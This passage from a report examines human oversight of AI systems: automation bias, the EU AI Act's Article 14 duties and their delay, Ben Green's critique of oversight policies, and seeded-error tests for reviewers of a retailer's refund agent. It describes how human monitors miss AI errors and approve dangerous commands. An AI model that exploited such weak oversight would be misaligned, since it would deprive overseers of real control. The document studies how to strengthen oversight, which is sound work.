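The starting score could do harm in a real product because a new user would get the message for under-trust even if nobody had tested the system on her kind of task. That message reads, "The system performs well in general. You can rely on it to improve efficiency."

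Ding and colleagues conclude that reducing each side to a single number hides why the two differ. They want the next version to keep the evidence behind each score and to start from performance on the task at hand. The software also treats acceptance as a sign of trust, so a person who reads every source before accepting an answer would look much like one who accepts it unread. For now, the retailer would learn more by recording whether its team leader opens the courier's record than by estimating how she feels about the agent.

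### What Article 14 requires

In Europe, the law may require some companies to take automation bias into account. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

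According to a legal summary in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the Act sets few specific technical design requirements and leaves much of the choice to the provider. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The retailer's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but a similar dashboard for choosing its staff would fall in the first.

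Making people aware of automation bias does little to protect them from it. Warnings did not stop the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment from following wrong instructions, and they barely affected the trust scores in CRiDiT. A provider that used a banner about overreliance to meet this part of Article 14 might not change anyone's behaviour. The broader requirement for effective oversight is more demanding, but the lawyers at the seminar were still asking how effective oversight must be and how technical standards should define that level.

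### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they call for. He argues that the policies then do harm by making it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. Officials and suppliers can blame the human overseer for errors that the overseer had little chance of catching.

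Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could review the agency's justification and evidence before it adopts the system.

Langer and colleagues are more hopeful and treat oversight as something organisations can improve through better design, training and enough time. They want organisations to compare designs, measure how often people detect and correct errors, and keep revising their oversight arrangements. They also describe oversight as the last layer of protection, which depends on the others. Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's criticism of current practice but believe that better design and working conditions can help.

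The research on routine approvals supports Green's doubts. Professional testers let most dangerous commands through, and in experiments with a stronger AI, adding a person made results worse on average. But people improved when they knew the subject, saw the relevant evidence or got feedback on their mistakes. These findings count against the claim that people can never oversee AI well, though few come from real workplaces and none shows that the improvement lasts for years.

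Both sides accept testing, but they differ over who has to prove that oversight works and what happens in the meantime. Green argues that an agency without good evidence that oversight works should not adopt the algorithm. An organisation that follows the iterative approach might run the system while it improves the dashboard. That is reasonable for £60 refunds that it can cancel before the evening, but much harder to defend for decisions about benefits or jail, where each failed version harms the people affected.

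The retailer can reduce this disagreement by deciding in advance how it will act on the test results. Before the agent handles warranty claims, the retailer could require reviewers to catch at least 70% of 100 seeded errors while rejecting no more than 5% of good answers. If they catch only 20%, it could lower the agent's spending limit, send the claims to people or delay the launch. If managers would go ahead whatever the result, the test would give them the same false assurance that Green says a reviewer gives.
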